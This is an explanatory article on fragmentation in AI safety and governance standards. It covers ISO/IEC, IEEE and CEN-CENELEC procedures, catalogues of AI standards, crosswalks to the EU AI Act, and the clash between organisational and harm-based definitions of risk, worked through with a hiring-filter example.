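# Fragmentation and Inconsistency in AI Safety, Reliability and Governance Standards

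## Who writes AI standards, and what it means for them to conflict

AI standards are published documents that set agreed requirements, guidance or definitions for people who build, test, buy or run AI systems. International organisations, European and national bodies, engineering societies and government agencies write them, and AI companies publish comparable rules for their own products. Several hundred now exist. No single authority assigns the work, so the documents overlap. Two committees may define the same word differently or set different limits for the same property, and no committee covers some subjects. Writers on AI governance call this fragmentation. How much harm it does depends on how often the documents conflict rather than merely differ.

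### What counts as a standard

Standards bodies share a definition of a standard. HZN, the Croatian standards institute, words it as a document with rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use, agreed by consensus and approved by a recognised body. The European Union's law on standardisation, Regulation 1025/2012 (European Union, 2024), adds that compliance is not compulsory. The US International Trade Administration explains that compliance with a standard is also voluntary under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, whereas compliance with a "technical regulation" is mandatory.

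A law binds everyone within its scope, and an authority enforces it. An ethical principle, such as those in the OECD's AI Principles, names a value like fairness or accountability without specifying how to check for it. A company policy binds the company's own staff. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard is such a policy, despite its name. Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, draws similar distinctions and warns that the categories overlap. For example, Schiff counts the AI Risk Management Framework among the standards for organisational processes, although a government agency, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), wrote it and no committee of countries voted on it.

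Voluntary standards can become binding in practice, most directly when a law refers to them. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) gives the example of the US workplace-safety regulator, which often refers to documents from the American National Standards Institute. Governments sometimes write the standard themselves. The US federal standard for child car seats runs to more than 18,000 words and even specifies the temperature at which testers must wash the dummies' clothes. Public buyers can also make adherence a condition of a contract. Courts may use a standard to judge whether a firm behaved reasonably, which gives firms a reason to follow it in case they face a liability claim. Once auditors offer certification, customers can start to insist on it.

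These routes determine whether a conflict matters. A company can ignore a conflict between two documents it doesn't have to follow, but it has a problem when a regulator cites one and its largest customer demands the other.

### The bodies

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have national standards bodies as their members. They develop AI standards together in a subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which first met in 2018 and has about forty active member countries. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional society whose standards arm, IEEE SA, also produces AI standards. The Ada Lovelace Institute says these sometimes compete with the ISO/IEC standards and sometimes complement them. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, writes technical standards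 for communications, including some on AI. NIST published the first version of its framework in 2023 after several rounds of public consultation.

In Europe, CEN and CENELEC are the regional counterparts of ISO and IEC. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee, JTC 21, which drafts standards to support the EU's AI Act. ETSI, which grew out of telecommunications, is the third standards organisation that the EU recognises. China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, also works on the security of AI systems. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that the Chinese government has traditionally controlled standard-setting tightly, though its strategy now gives industry a larger role. Sector bodies such as SAE International, which covers vehicles, also publish their own documents.

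### How a committee reaches agreement

Standards bodies use "consensus" to mean something weaker than unanimity. ISO/IEC (2026), the two organisations' first fully shared set of procedures, defines it as general agreement in which no important part of the interests concerned sustains opposition on a substantial issue. The committee's leadership judges whether consensus has been reached. It must hear objectors and try in good faith to resolve their objections, but it need not succeed, and sustained opposition does not amount to a veto.

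A proposal for a new international standard needs the support of two-thirds of the committee's participating members who vote, and at least four or five of them must nominate experts. A working group then writes the draft. According to ISO, its members act as independent experts, not as national delegates. The draft then goes to the full committee, where countries comment on it before a twelve-week vote. In joint ISO/IEC committees, each country has one vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. The count excludes abstentions and negative votes submitted without a technical reason. If the committee then makes technical changes, a final vote follows under the same thresholds.

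When only committee members vote, a draft in effect needs three-quarters approval to meet both conditions. If thirty participating members vote, 21 for and 9 against, the 70 per cent in favour clears the two-thirds mark, but the draft fails because 30 per cent of the votes are negative. If ten countries outside the committee also vote, all in favour, the negative share drops to 9 in 40, or 22.5 per cent, and the draft passes.

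The European voting rules give larger countries more weight. Under CEN-CENELEC procedures, a CEN standard needs 55 per cent of the votes cast, and the countries in favour must hold at least 65 per cent of the population of all those voting. CENELEC requires a simple majority and 71 per cent of the weighted votes. When the European Commission has requested the work, an EU law that took effect in July 2023 reserves the decisions for the national bodies of the European Economic Area (EEA), as CEN-CENELEC (2023) announced. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy*, the organisations therefore count the votes on such work twice, once for all members and once for EEA members only, and the EEA members decide if the two results still differ after discussion. The British standards body is still a member but has no vote in the EEA count.

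Individuals or organisations vote on IEEE standards, rather than countries. Under the IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual*, they join a balloting group for a single standard. Three-quarters of the group must return a ballot, and three-quarters of those voting for or against must approve. A vote against counts only if the voter gives reasons. No single interest, such as producers or users, may make up more than a third of the group. A group of individuals should have at least ten members, so a few dozen engineers can approve an IEEE standard on a subject that forty governments' standards bodies are still negotiating at SC 42. Groups with different voters will often reach different compromises, even when everyone involved is competent and means well.

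### Process and product

Some standards appear to disagree only because they regulate different things. A management-system standard covers an organisation's policies, objectives, responsibilities and processes. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the management-system standard for AI. A product-safety standard, such as the American child-seat standard, covers the harm that a product may do to people. ISO/IEC rules bar management-system standards from containing product specifications, test methods or performance levels. A customer who sees a 42001 certificate therefore learns that the supplier has an orderly way of handling AI, but not how often the supplier's model gets things wrong. The two types of standard also define "risk" differently.

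Standards also differ in whether they govern process or outcome. A process standard prescribes steps, such as documenting where data came from or consulting the people affected. An outcome standard sets a result that the system must reach and lets the maker choose how. Schiff offers the NIST framework as an example of a process standard. The nearest AI example of an outcome standard in Schiff's account is ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, a technical report on testing the robustness of neural networks, but like most such documents it sets no numerical threshold. Auditors can verify a process fairly easily, but companies may follow the steps superficially. Outcome standards leave more room for invention but are harder to audit and easier to game.

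Casovan points out in *Notes from the AI Governance Center* that there are also standards for people, such as professional certificates in AI governance. A process standard and an outcome standard on the same subject seldom conflict. For example, a hospital can document its tests as the process standard requires and also reach the accuracy that the outcome standard requires.

### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

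European law has a formal way to give voluntary standards legal effect. According to the European Ombudsman, EU legislators have since 1985 limited many product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards. A harmonised standard is a European standard that CEN, CENELEC or ETSI adopts at the European Commission's request to support an EU law.

The European Commission has asked for standards in ten areas to support the AI Act, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Committee experts write the text. Commission officials do not draft, but they attend the meetings to check that the drafts fit the law. After each standard is published, the Commission reviews it and cites it in the EU's Official Journal if it finds that the text reflects the legal requirements.

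That citation creates a presumption of conformity. Authorities must presume that a provider who follows the cited standard meets the relevant legal requirements, unless they can prove otherwise. A provider may show compliance by other means, but this takes more work and gives less certainty. Under *Article 40* of the EU AI Act, the presumption applies only to the extent that the standard covers the requirements. An annex to each cited standard maps the legal requirements to the standard's clauses. A table that matches the provisions of one document to those of another is called a crosswalk.

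Conformity assessment checks whether a product or organisation meets the stated requirements. It can be done by the maker, a customer or an independent body, which standards bodies call first-, second- and third-party assessment respectively. Who does the assessment affects how differences between standards show up in practice. A maker assessing its own product can decide what an ambiguous clause means, while two outside assessors may interpret the same clause differently.

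### Five kinds of inconsistency

Standards bodies have rules against conflict, and these are strongest inside a single organisation. While CEN and CENELEC prepare a European standard, their members must generally not publish national standards on the same subject. Once the European standard is published, members must adopt it unchanged and withdraw any conflicting national standard. No European standard may conflict with another. Under ISO/IEC rules, a sector-specific management-system standard likewise must not alter, duplicate or contradict the general standard it builds on. Enforcement is limited, however, because the group that coordinates management-system standards can advise a committee that wants to depart from the text these standards share, but cannot stop it.

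Obligations between organisations are weaker. The WTO agreement includes a voluntary code under which standards bodies should build on international standards unless those would be "ineffective or inappropriate", and a body can usually argue that they are. Agreements between CEN and ISO, and between CENELEC and IEC, let them share drafting and vote in parallel. IEEE SA encourages other organisations to adopt its standards and can adopt theirs, but its manual does not require it to.

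The rules also don't explain what a conflict is. CEN-CENELEC define a conflicting national standard circularly, as one that has the same scope as a European standard and requirements that conflict with it. Five situations can be called a conflict.

| Kind | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication | Two documents require the same thing in different forms. | Two standards require a list of training-data sources, one as a spreadsheet and one as a signed report. |
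| Difference of meaning | Two documents use one word for different things. | "Robust" means resistant to deliberate attack in one standard and tolerant of blurred camera images in another. |
| Difference of strictness | Two documents address the same property but set different thresholds or demand different evidence. | One standard allows a pedestrian detector to miss 1 person in 1,000, and another allows 1 in 10,000. |
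| Contradiction | No system or organisation can satisfy both requirements together. | One standard requires an operator to keep every conversation for five years, and another to erase every conversation after thirty days. |
| Gap | No document in force covers the matter. | No standard covers who must switch off an AI system when its supplier goes bankrupt. |

Only one of these is a conflict in the logical sense, which means that no system can meet both requirements. With the pedestrian detector, any system that misses at most 1 person in 10,000 also misses at most 1 in 1,000, so a maker who meets the stricter limit has met both. With duplication, the two requirements are the same in substance, but the maker has to do the paperwork twice.

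Two standards can therefore differ on almost every page without contradicting each other. The Commission considers the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 out of line with the quality management system that the AI Act requires, and has asked for a new standard. This means extra work for a company that already holds a 42001 certificate, but the company can run both systems, and nothing in the Commission's explanation suggests otherwise.

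Differences of meaning are harder to classify, because two documents cannot be compared until someone has established what their terms mean. These differences can make compatible documents look contradictory. They can also hide a disagreement. Someone compiling a crosswalk, a table that matches clauses across documents, may see "robust" in both and record an agreement, even though the word means something different in each. A manufacturer who relies on that table may test its cameras thoroughly against fog but never against an attacker.

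Two requirements contradict each other only if both apply to the same system at the same time. If the five-year retention rule covers hospitals and the thirty-day deletion rule covers shops, they can conflict only where a system falls under both, as in a hospital pharmacy. Both must also be mandatory, since a firm can decline a recommendation and still comply. An exception can also prevent a conflict. If the deletion rule requires a firm to erase conversations "unless another obligation requires their retention", the firm can keep them for five years and comply with both rules.

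Comparing documents two at a time can also miss a contradiction. Imagine one standard that requires a medical assistant to run entirely on a handheld device, another that caps the device's memory, and a third that sets a minimum model size too large for that memory. A product can meet any two of these requirements: it can run a small model on the limited device, a large model on a handheld with more memory, or a large model on a remote server. No product can meet all three, but a crosswalk between any two of the standards would show no conflict.

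## Inventories of AI standards

Several organisations keep catalogues of AI standards, because nobody can check two standards for conflict without knowing that both exist. Researchers have counted and sorted the entries, and a few have also matched the contents of standards to a law or to another standard.

### Counting documents

The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, runs an online catalogue called the AI Standards Hub. Schiff analysed 517 of its entries and found that ISO/IEC, IEEE and ITU were among the most active bodies, with more than 50 entries each. The Hub sorts its entries by domain, topic and type. The domains include telecommunications, autonomous vehicles, healthcare and manufacturing, and the topics include system architecture, data management, safety and corporate governance. Some entries define terms, some describe test methods and others set out management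 processes. The catalogue includes a British framework for validating AI in healthcare, a European document on the use of AI to nudge people's behaviour, and an IEEE project on protecting children from misuse of generative models.

The true number of standards is lower than 517. Schiff points out that the Hub lists some versions of the same standard separately. IEEE 3302, for example, appears three times, as versions 1, 1.1 and 1.2. Many early drafts lack some of the data, so the totals by category don't add up to 517. The categories also overlap.

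Adoption by other standards bodies inflates the count further. When a regional or national body adopts an international document, the same text gets a new number. The AI Standards Hub's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* page lists an ISO/IEC report on bias under both a European and a British number. It is also unclear which documents count as AI standards. In April 2026 the Hub listed a document from VDI, the association of German engineers, on communication networks for building sites, which have several uses, including AI-supported progress monitoring.

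A large number of standards is not necessarily a problem. Schiff cites a 2010 study that found more than 250 technical standards in the design of a single laptop. Laptops still work, largely because the standards cover different parts, such as the wireless link, the display connector and the battery. Several hundred AI standards could likewise cover separate areas, or they could overlap, and the count alone does not show which. Schiff doubts that they are so neatly separated, and attributes part of the overlap to poor coordination and strategic behaviour by the organisations involved.

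ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database*, a newer and larger catalogue, covers more than 870 standards and related technical publications, some still in development. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, also from ITU, lists the participating bodies as ITU, ISO, IEC, IEEE and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's basic protocols. The database opened in July 2025 at a summit in Geneva. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* traces the idea to the Global Digital Compact, a United Nations agreement that proposed an exchange for information about AI standards.

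Price (2025) reports in *Research Tools* that the database had just over 700 entries at its launch. The increase since then does not measure how fast committees are writing standards, because the total also rises when another standards body joins and adds its older documents. The difference between the database's 870 entries and the Hub's 517 does not show how many standards the Hub missed, because the two catalogues draw on different bodies and use different inclusion criteria.

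Each entry in the database has labels for the industry, the human activity that the AI system automates and the area of application. A supplier of hospital software can use these labels to find documents on medical imaging, for example. The database links to pages where users can download the documents or find out how to buy them, but it doesn't hold the documents itself, so a supplier who wants to compare two clauses still has to obtain and read both texts.

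### Counting risks

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere maintain the AI Risk Repository, which collects the risks named in other documents. Its first version, in August 2024, drew on 43 frameworks and classifications. Version 4, announced in December 2025, added nine documents to the previous version, bringing the total to 74 (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025). *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,725 risk categories in those 74 documents. Most of the documents are research papers and only 15 are reports, so the repository is more an inventory of how people describe AI risks than of standards, though standards committees have to name and categorize the same risks.

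The team searched research databases, followed citations and asked experts for suggestions. It then copied each document's risk categories, keeping the original wording where possible. To merge them, the researchers took an existing classification, tried to sort the categories into it, and revised it until it fitted. The result has seven domains and 24 subdomains. The team could place 1,506 of the 1,725 categories. The rest were too vague or did not describe a risk. One, for example, read only "governance - regulation".

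Slattery and colleagues found that the average framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and that individual frameworks cover between 1 and 20. Most frameworks overlap to some extent, since more than three-quarters of them address failures and limitations of AI systems, but two average frameworks could in principle have no subdomain in common. Only 7 per cent address the risks that arise when several AI systems interact, and 3 per cent consider the welfare of AI systems. These are gaps in the sense used in the previous section, though it may be reasonable for a framework for chatbots to leave out some subdomains.

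The repository also documents cases where frameworks use the same term differently. For example, "privacy" in one framework concerns models that leak sensitive information from their training data, while in another it means freedom from government surveillance. The repository places leaks under privacy and surveillance under malicious use.

That sorting depends on the team's judgement. The researchers did not have two people extract and code every risk independently, and they have not yet tested whether outsiders would put a new risk in the same category. Coders who disagree about whether two risks are the same will also disagree about how much the frameworks overlap.

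The same approach is spreading to laws and policies. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, reports that MIT and CSET have sorted more than 1,000 AI governance documents by the risks, industries and stages of development they cover.

### Matching standards to the AI Act

The European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, began matching standards to the AI Act while the Act was still a proposal. In *AI Standardisation Landscape*, Nativi and De Nigris (2021) started with about 140 specifications and narrowed them to about 90 that dealt with AI risks across industries. They relied mainly on abstracts and expert opinion for these, and kept all the answers where the experts disagreed. They then studied the full text of 22 documents from ISO/IEC and ETSI, many of them drafts.

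The pair first divided the proposal's eight requirements for high-risk AI systems into about two dozen parts. They drew up keywords for each requirement, and a program searched the standards for them. Experts judged whether the passages it found were relevant. Each part then received a 1 if the standard contained any relevant text and a 0 if not. A standard's score for a requirement was the average over that requirement's parts. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 addressed five of the six parts of the risk management requirement, so it scored 5/6, or 0.83.

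| Requirement in the 2021 proposal | Documents scoring 0.5 or more, of 22 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Data and data governance | 14 | 0.5 |
| Technical documentation | 3 | 0.5 |
| Record-keeping | 1 | 0.5 |
| Transparency and information to users | 5 | 1 |
| Human oversight | 3 | 1 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 11 | 1 |
| Risk management system | 5 | 0.83 |
| Quality management system | 9 | 1 |

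In the first row, fourteen documents scored exactly 0.5 on data governance because they all addressed the data sets used to train and test models and none addressed high-risk systems that involve no training. More documents on training and test data would not have raised the highest score. Nativi and De Nigris found two other subjects that no document covered: a single file for all technical documentation, and whether children are likely to have access to the system. They did not think every gap needed a new standard. The proposal already listed in detail what the technical documentation must contain, so a standard on it might have been unnecessary.

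Researchers can use crowding to decide where to look for conflicts. Fourteen documents make 91 pairs, which a small team could read. The 517 entries in the Hub make more than 133,000 pairs, most of them of unrelated entries.

Nativi and De Nigris also gave each standard an overall score, and ISO/IEC 42001 received the highest, 0.79. The score averages only the requirements on which a standard scored above zero, so as not to penalise specialised documents. As a result, a narrow document can outscore a broad one. An ETSI document on AI security scored 0.5 on the requirement for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and zero on the other seven, so its overall score was 0.5. ISO/IEC 24668, on managing big-data analytics, scored above zero on seven of the eight requirements but received only 0.30 overall. Averaged over all eight, the ETSI document would have scored 0.06 and the ISO/IEC one 0.26.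 A separate "suitability" score also took account of how finished a document was, how widely it applied, its type and whether there was a procedure for checking compliance.

*Artificial Intelligence Standardisation Landscape Update* (Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues, 2023) examined eight IEEE documents. One of them, the draft transparency standard P7001, contained guidance on recording an AI system's decisions and internal events. Record-keeping had seemed to have almost no coverage in 2021, partly because the detailed analysis that year had left out IEEE standards. The IEEE draft on bias was also further along than the corresponding ISO/IEC work. But the report found that IEEE 7000, a process for building ethical values into a design, covered too little of what happens after the design stage, and that the highest levels of transparency in P7001 required explanations that developers might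 be unable to produce.

Four months later, *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2023) concluded that the international standards under consideration partly covered the Act's requirements, and that planned European standards would address many of the remaining gaps. JTC 21, the committee developing the European standards, is also drafting a guide to how its standards relate to one another and to the Act. Following the guide will not create a presumption of conformity, according to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*.

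### How to make a crosswalk, and what a match hides

A crosswalk applies the same method to two documents in more detail. NIST, for example, has published one between its AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on managing AI risk. The framework groups its recommended outcomes under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. For each outcome, the compiler of a crosswalk enters in a table the numbers of any clauses in the other document that cover the same subject. An empty cell indicates a possible gap, while the listed clauses save a company from searching for them itself and may let it reuse evidence it has already gathered.

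A compiler who compares two documents by working through the first one's list will find everything in it that the second lacks, but can easily overlook material that only the second contains. Finding that material requires a second pass that checks the second document's list against the first.

A filled cell also records only that the compiler judged two passages to be about the same thing. For example, the Joint Research Centre scored the match between ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act's risk management requirement at 0.83. Both call for an organisation to identify and evaluate risks, but three years later the Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* described a basic difference. The Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI. The high score therefore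 doesn't necessarily mean that a company following the standard has done most of what the Act requires.

Suppose a bank's credit model wrongly rejects one applicant in 5,000. The bank may rate this a minor risk because it loses little business, but the harm is serious for the rejected applicant, who can't buy a home. Two risk assessments could therefore fill the matching cells of a crosswalk and reach opposite conclusions about the same fault. The keyword search could not have detected this difference, because both texts use the word "risk".

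A document can also match a requirement closely even if it offers only guidance. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety (the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly), scored 1 for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and 0.83 for risk management. However, the Joint Research Centre notes that documents containing only guidance and recommendations cannot be used for presumption of conformity.

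Differences in strictness also disappear. Under the 2021 scoring, one relevant sentence received a score of 1, the same as a chapter of detailed requirements, and a standard that required 99 per cent accuracy would have scored no higher than one that required 90 per cent. Contradictory rules would also have counted as coverage. The five-year retention rule and the thirty-day deletion rule from the previous section are both about record-keeping, so a compiler would enter them in the same row, and the row would look better covered than if it contained only one of them.

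## Two meanings of risk in management and product-safety standards

Standards on AI risk define "risk" in two ways. Management standards define it as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on objectives. Product-safety standards define it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. A company that sells AI systems in Europe may have to work with both definitions. The difference explains how two assessments of the bank's credit model in the previous section could reach opposite conclusions.

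### The definitions side by side

ISO 31000, the general international guideline on risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect, according to a note, is a deviation in either direction from what the organisation expected. If a company expects to sell 1,000 licences but may sell anything from 700 to 1,400, its risk in this sense includes the chance of selling 1,400. ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on AI risk, follows ISO 31000's terms and clause structure. According to the British edition, BSI's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2024), risk management is meant to create and protect value, and AI can bring an organisation new risks "with positive or negative consequences on objectives". ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, shortens the definition of risk to "effect of uncertainty".

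ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for committees that write about safety in standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Risk in this sense is never good, and the best possible result is to have none. The AI Act uses the same definition. The European Commission's slide presentation *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024) notes that this definition matches Guide 51 and other EU product laws, and contrasts it with the definition of risk as the "effect of uncertainty".

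NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has elements of both meanings. It defines risk as a composite measure of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, which can be positive, negative or both. For negative consequences, risk depends on the size of the harm and its likelihood, much as in Guide 51. The framework counts harm to individuals, groups, organisations, society and the environment, so the same assessment includes a firm's own losses and its customers' injuries.

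| Document | Meaning of risk | Can risk be good? | What the effects or harms concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 | Effect of uncertainty on objectives | Yes | The organisation's objectives, which may include protecting other people |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Effect of uncertainty | Yes | The organisation, individuals and societies |
| NIST framework | Probability of an event and magnitude of its consequences | Yes | People, organisations, society and the environment |
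| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | Probability and severity of harm | No | Health, property and the environment |
| EU AI Act, rules on risk management | Probability and severity of harm | No | Health, safety and fundamental rights |
| prEN 18228 (May 2026 draft) | Probability and severity of harm | No | Health and fundamental rights |

The last row is the draft European standard on AI risk management. The standard had to settle what counts as harm, because the AI Act defines risk in terms of harm but does not define harm. The Commission's slides give the usual meaning in EU product law, "injury or damage", which doesn't obviously cover a breach of someone's rights.

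JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards, has therefore written its own definition, but it differs between two drafts. In CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the October 2025 draft of a standard on quality management, harm includes damage to property or the environment. This definition is attributed there to a working version of prEN 18228, the draft standard on risk management. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue entry that reproduces the opening clauses of prEN 18228, shows that the committee had removed property and the environment from the definition by May 2026. Such damage now counts only when it can injure people or interfere with their fundamental rights. If an AI-controlled sluice drains a pond and kills the fish but endangers nobody, this is harm under the 2025 draft on quality management but probably not under the 2026 draft on risk management.

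The May 2026 draft contains a similar mismatch. It uses the AI Act's definition of a "serious incident", which includes serious harm to property or the environment, but cross-references its own narrower definition of harm. The committee can still correct this before publication. The two drafts are meant for use together, and the same committee wrote them seven months apart, so separate organisations working years apart are likely to diverge further.

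### Illustration: a hiring filter

The figures in this example are invented. An employer builds an AI filter for job applications and uses it on its own vacancies. Each year the filter wrongly rejects 500 qualified applicants. The employer expects to pay 40,000 euros a year in claims from rejected applicants, and saves 500,000 euros in recruiters' time.

On a narrow reading of organisational risk, the employer's objective is to recruit more cheaply. The filter has an expected gain of 460,000 euros, so the employer keeps it. The 500 applicants affect this calculation only through the claims they may bring, which average 80 euros per person. Claims would have to average 1,000 euros per person to cancel the saving.

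This reading also gives the employer a reason to be secretive, because applicants who never learn why the filter rejected them are less likely to sue. If the employer stops giving reasons and expected claims fall to 10,000 euros, its risk falls by three-quarters, but 500 people still lose a job they might have had, and now they can't contest the decision.

An assessment based on harm starts with the applicants. If 20,000 people apply each year, an average applicant has a 2.5 per cent chance of being wrongly rejected. The severity varies, since some may find another job within a week while others may go months without pay. If each wrongful rejection costs the applicant 2,000 euros on average, applicants together lose a million euros a year, twice what the employer saves.

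Under the European draft, though, a lost wage is not automatically harm, because the definition covers damage to health and interference with fundamental rights. A filter that makes random mistakes may not interfere with anyone's rights, but one that rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men probably does, because EU law prohibits sex discrimination in employment. Interference does not require material loss, so a woman rejected because of her sex counts as harmed even if she finds a better job the next day. To estimate the risk, the employer must therefore find out who the 500 people are and why the filter rejected them, and it must leave out the 500,000 euros it saves.

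A definition of risk limited to harm also has a weakness. Suppose the recruiters whom the filter replaced mistakenly rejected 800 qualified applicants a year, compared with the filter's 500. Under ISO 31000's definition, the 300 fewer mistakes can count as a positive effect, but a list of harms would include only the filter's 500. An employer using that list could therefore scrap the filter and leave applicants worse off, unless it compared the filter with the alternative when deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

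### From hazard to residual risk in prEN 18228

On 7 May 2026, CEN sent prEN 18228 to its members for comment and a vote. The public consultation in Germany ends on 11 November 2026, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), the entry for the draft from the German standards institute, DIN. The draft may still change, and iTeh Standards lists March 2027 as the publication date. The standard creates no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites a final version in the Official Journal.

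The draft is for providers, which the AI Act defines as those who develop an AI system, or have one developed, and put it on the market or into service under their own name. An employer that builds a hiring filter for its own use is also a provider. The process runs as follows, using the hiring filter as an example.

1. The provider describes the system's intended purpose and any misuse that it can reasonably foresee. The filter's purpose is to screen applications for office jobs. A foreseeable misuse is to run it on existing staff to decide whom to dismiss.
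2. The provider identifies hazards, meaning potential sources of harm, and the hazardous situations in which they can affect people. One hazard is training data from years when the firm hired few people with career breaks. The hazardous situation arises when a mother who has spent five years at home applies for a job.
3. The provider estimates the probability and severity of the harm. Severity does not have to be a number.
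4. The provider compares the estimate with its criteria for acceptable risk.
5. If the risk is too high, the provider reduces it. The AI Act lays down an order for this. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, for instance by retraining the filter on better data. Where it cannot eliminate a risk, it adds protective measures, such as a recruiter who checks rejections. It also gives users the necessary information and, where appropriate, training.
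6. The provider checks that the measures work and evaluates the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after them. It then evaluates all the residual risks together. A small disadvantage for people with career breaks and another for part-time workers may each be acceptable alone, but both may fall on the same women.
7. After release, the provider collects information about the system in use and acts on it if necessary.

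The draft has a separate chapter on testing, including tests in real-world conditions. Under the AI Act, providers must define the metrics and probabilistic thresholds before they test. The employer could not run the filter, find that it wrongly rejects 2.5 per cent of applicants, and then set the limit at 3 per cent.

Manufacturers of medical devices will recognize much of this. The "risk management file", in which a provider keeps its records, comes from ISO 14971, the risk standard for those devices. Most of the core terms take their definitions from Guide 51.

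The scope clause excludes "managing risk faced by organizations", such as the employer's expected 40,000 euros in claims. The committee appears to have added this exclusion late. The Slovenian summary in the iTeh Standards catalogue still describes risks with effects on individuals, organisations, the market and society. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (February 2026) gave a similar description and noted that a revised scope was awaiting approval. Under the newer scope, the employer cannot use its own gains to offset harm to applicants when estimating risk. It still has to manage its legal and financial risks, but it needs another document for that.

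The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but sets no acceptable levels itself. One provider could let a hiring filter wrongly reject up to 3 per cent of applicants, and another could allow 1 per cent. A filter that wrongly rejected 2.5 per cent would pass the first provider's test and fail the second's, although both providers followed the same standard. Some older engineering standards set numerical failure targets, but that is harder in a document that covers hiring filters, exam-marking software and medical devices. The Joint Research Centre acknowledged in 2024 that standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy thresholds for every high-risk system.

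The draft defines acceptable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society", so a provider cannot set the level by its own appetite for risk alone. Notes to the definitions recommend consulting affected people when setting the criteria, and one annex covers the evidence for those criteria. But the draft does not name a body to decide what society's values are. If an employer and a trade union disagree about whether 2.5 per cent is acceptable, a market surveillance authority or a court may have to decide.

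Fundamental rights are the main addition to the Guide 51 model, and they fit it awkwardly. The model works well for injuries such as burns and crushed fingers, which people can count and rank by severity. The draft distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may limit, from qualified rights, which the law allows to be limited under certain conditions. A provider can reasonably use probability and severity to judge interference with a qualified right, but for an absolute right, a criterion such as "no more than one violation per million uses" would allow violations that the draft's own definition rules out. The provider must also work out which rights apply to it, since some bind only states and others also bind companies, and it cannot do this from test data.

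An annex of about five pages covers fundamental rights, including how their protection varies and how to set acceptability criteria for interference with them. A one-page annex covers ISO 31000. Both annexes are informative, meaning they explain and advise but contain no requirements. A provider could therefore ignore the advice on rights and still conform to the standard by meeting the requirements in the main text.

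### ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286

The same division appears in management standards. ISO/IEC 42001 is for any organisation that provides or uses AI. An organisation that follows it writes an AI policy, sets objectives, assesses risks, chooses controls and reviews the results. The objectives must be consistent with the policy but can be commercial, such as filling vacancies 30 per cent faster.

EN 18286:2026 covers many of the same topics for a different purpose. It sets out the quality management system that Article 17 of the AI Act requires, and iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes it as primarily for organisations that put high-risk AI systems on the market or into service. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it was the first standard written for the Act to be published. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system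 for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) reports that it has applied as a harmonised standard since 14 October 2026.

In ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, "quality" includes meeting customers' expectations, but the October 2025 draft of the European standard EN 18286 defines it as the characteristics that fulfil regulatory requirements. The committee took the ISO definition, added the word "regulatory" and deleted "degree of", so quality is no longer a matter of degree. A hiring filter that customers love but that breaches the Act has no quality in this sense. Smith notes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the draft, that this surprises people new to quality systems for regulated products. EU product law has long used the word for the level of safety and other public goals that the law pursues.

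The European Commission requested this standard because it found that ISO/IEC 42001 did not align with the Act. Its 2024 slides list four problems with ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894: their objectives and terminology, including the definition of risk; their focus on the organisation, with little about the product; more guidance than requirements; and gaps in technical coverage. The third applies more to ISO/IEC 23894, which contains only recommendations, than to ISO/IEC 42001, which has enough firm requirements for auditors to certify organisations against it.

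Another reason, according to Smith, is that a harmonised standard cannot leave the choice of controls to the provider's discretion. ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation decide which of the controls in its annex it needs. The organisation must justify each control it leaves out, but it can base the justification on its own assessment of risk. Under the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, a provider may use methods other than harmonised standards to meet the Act's essential requirements, but it must document them and supply objective evidence that it meets every requirement.

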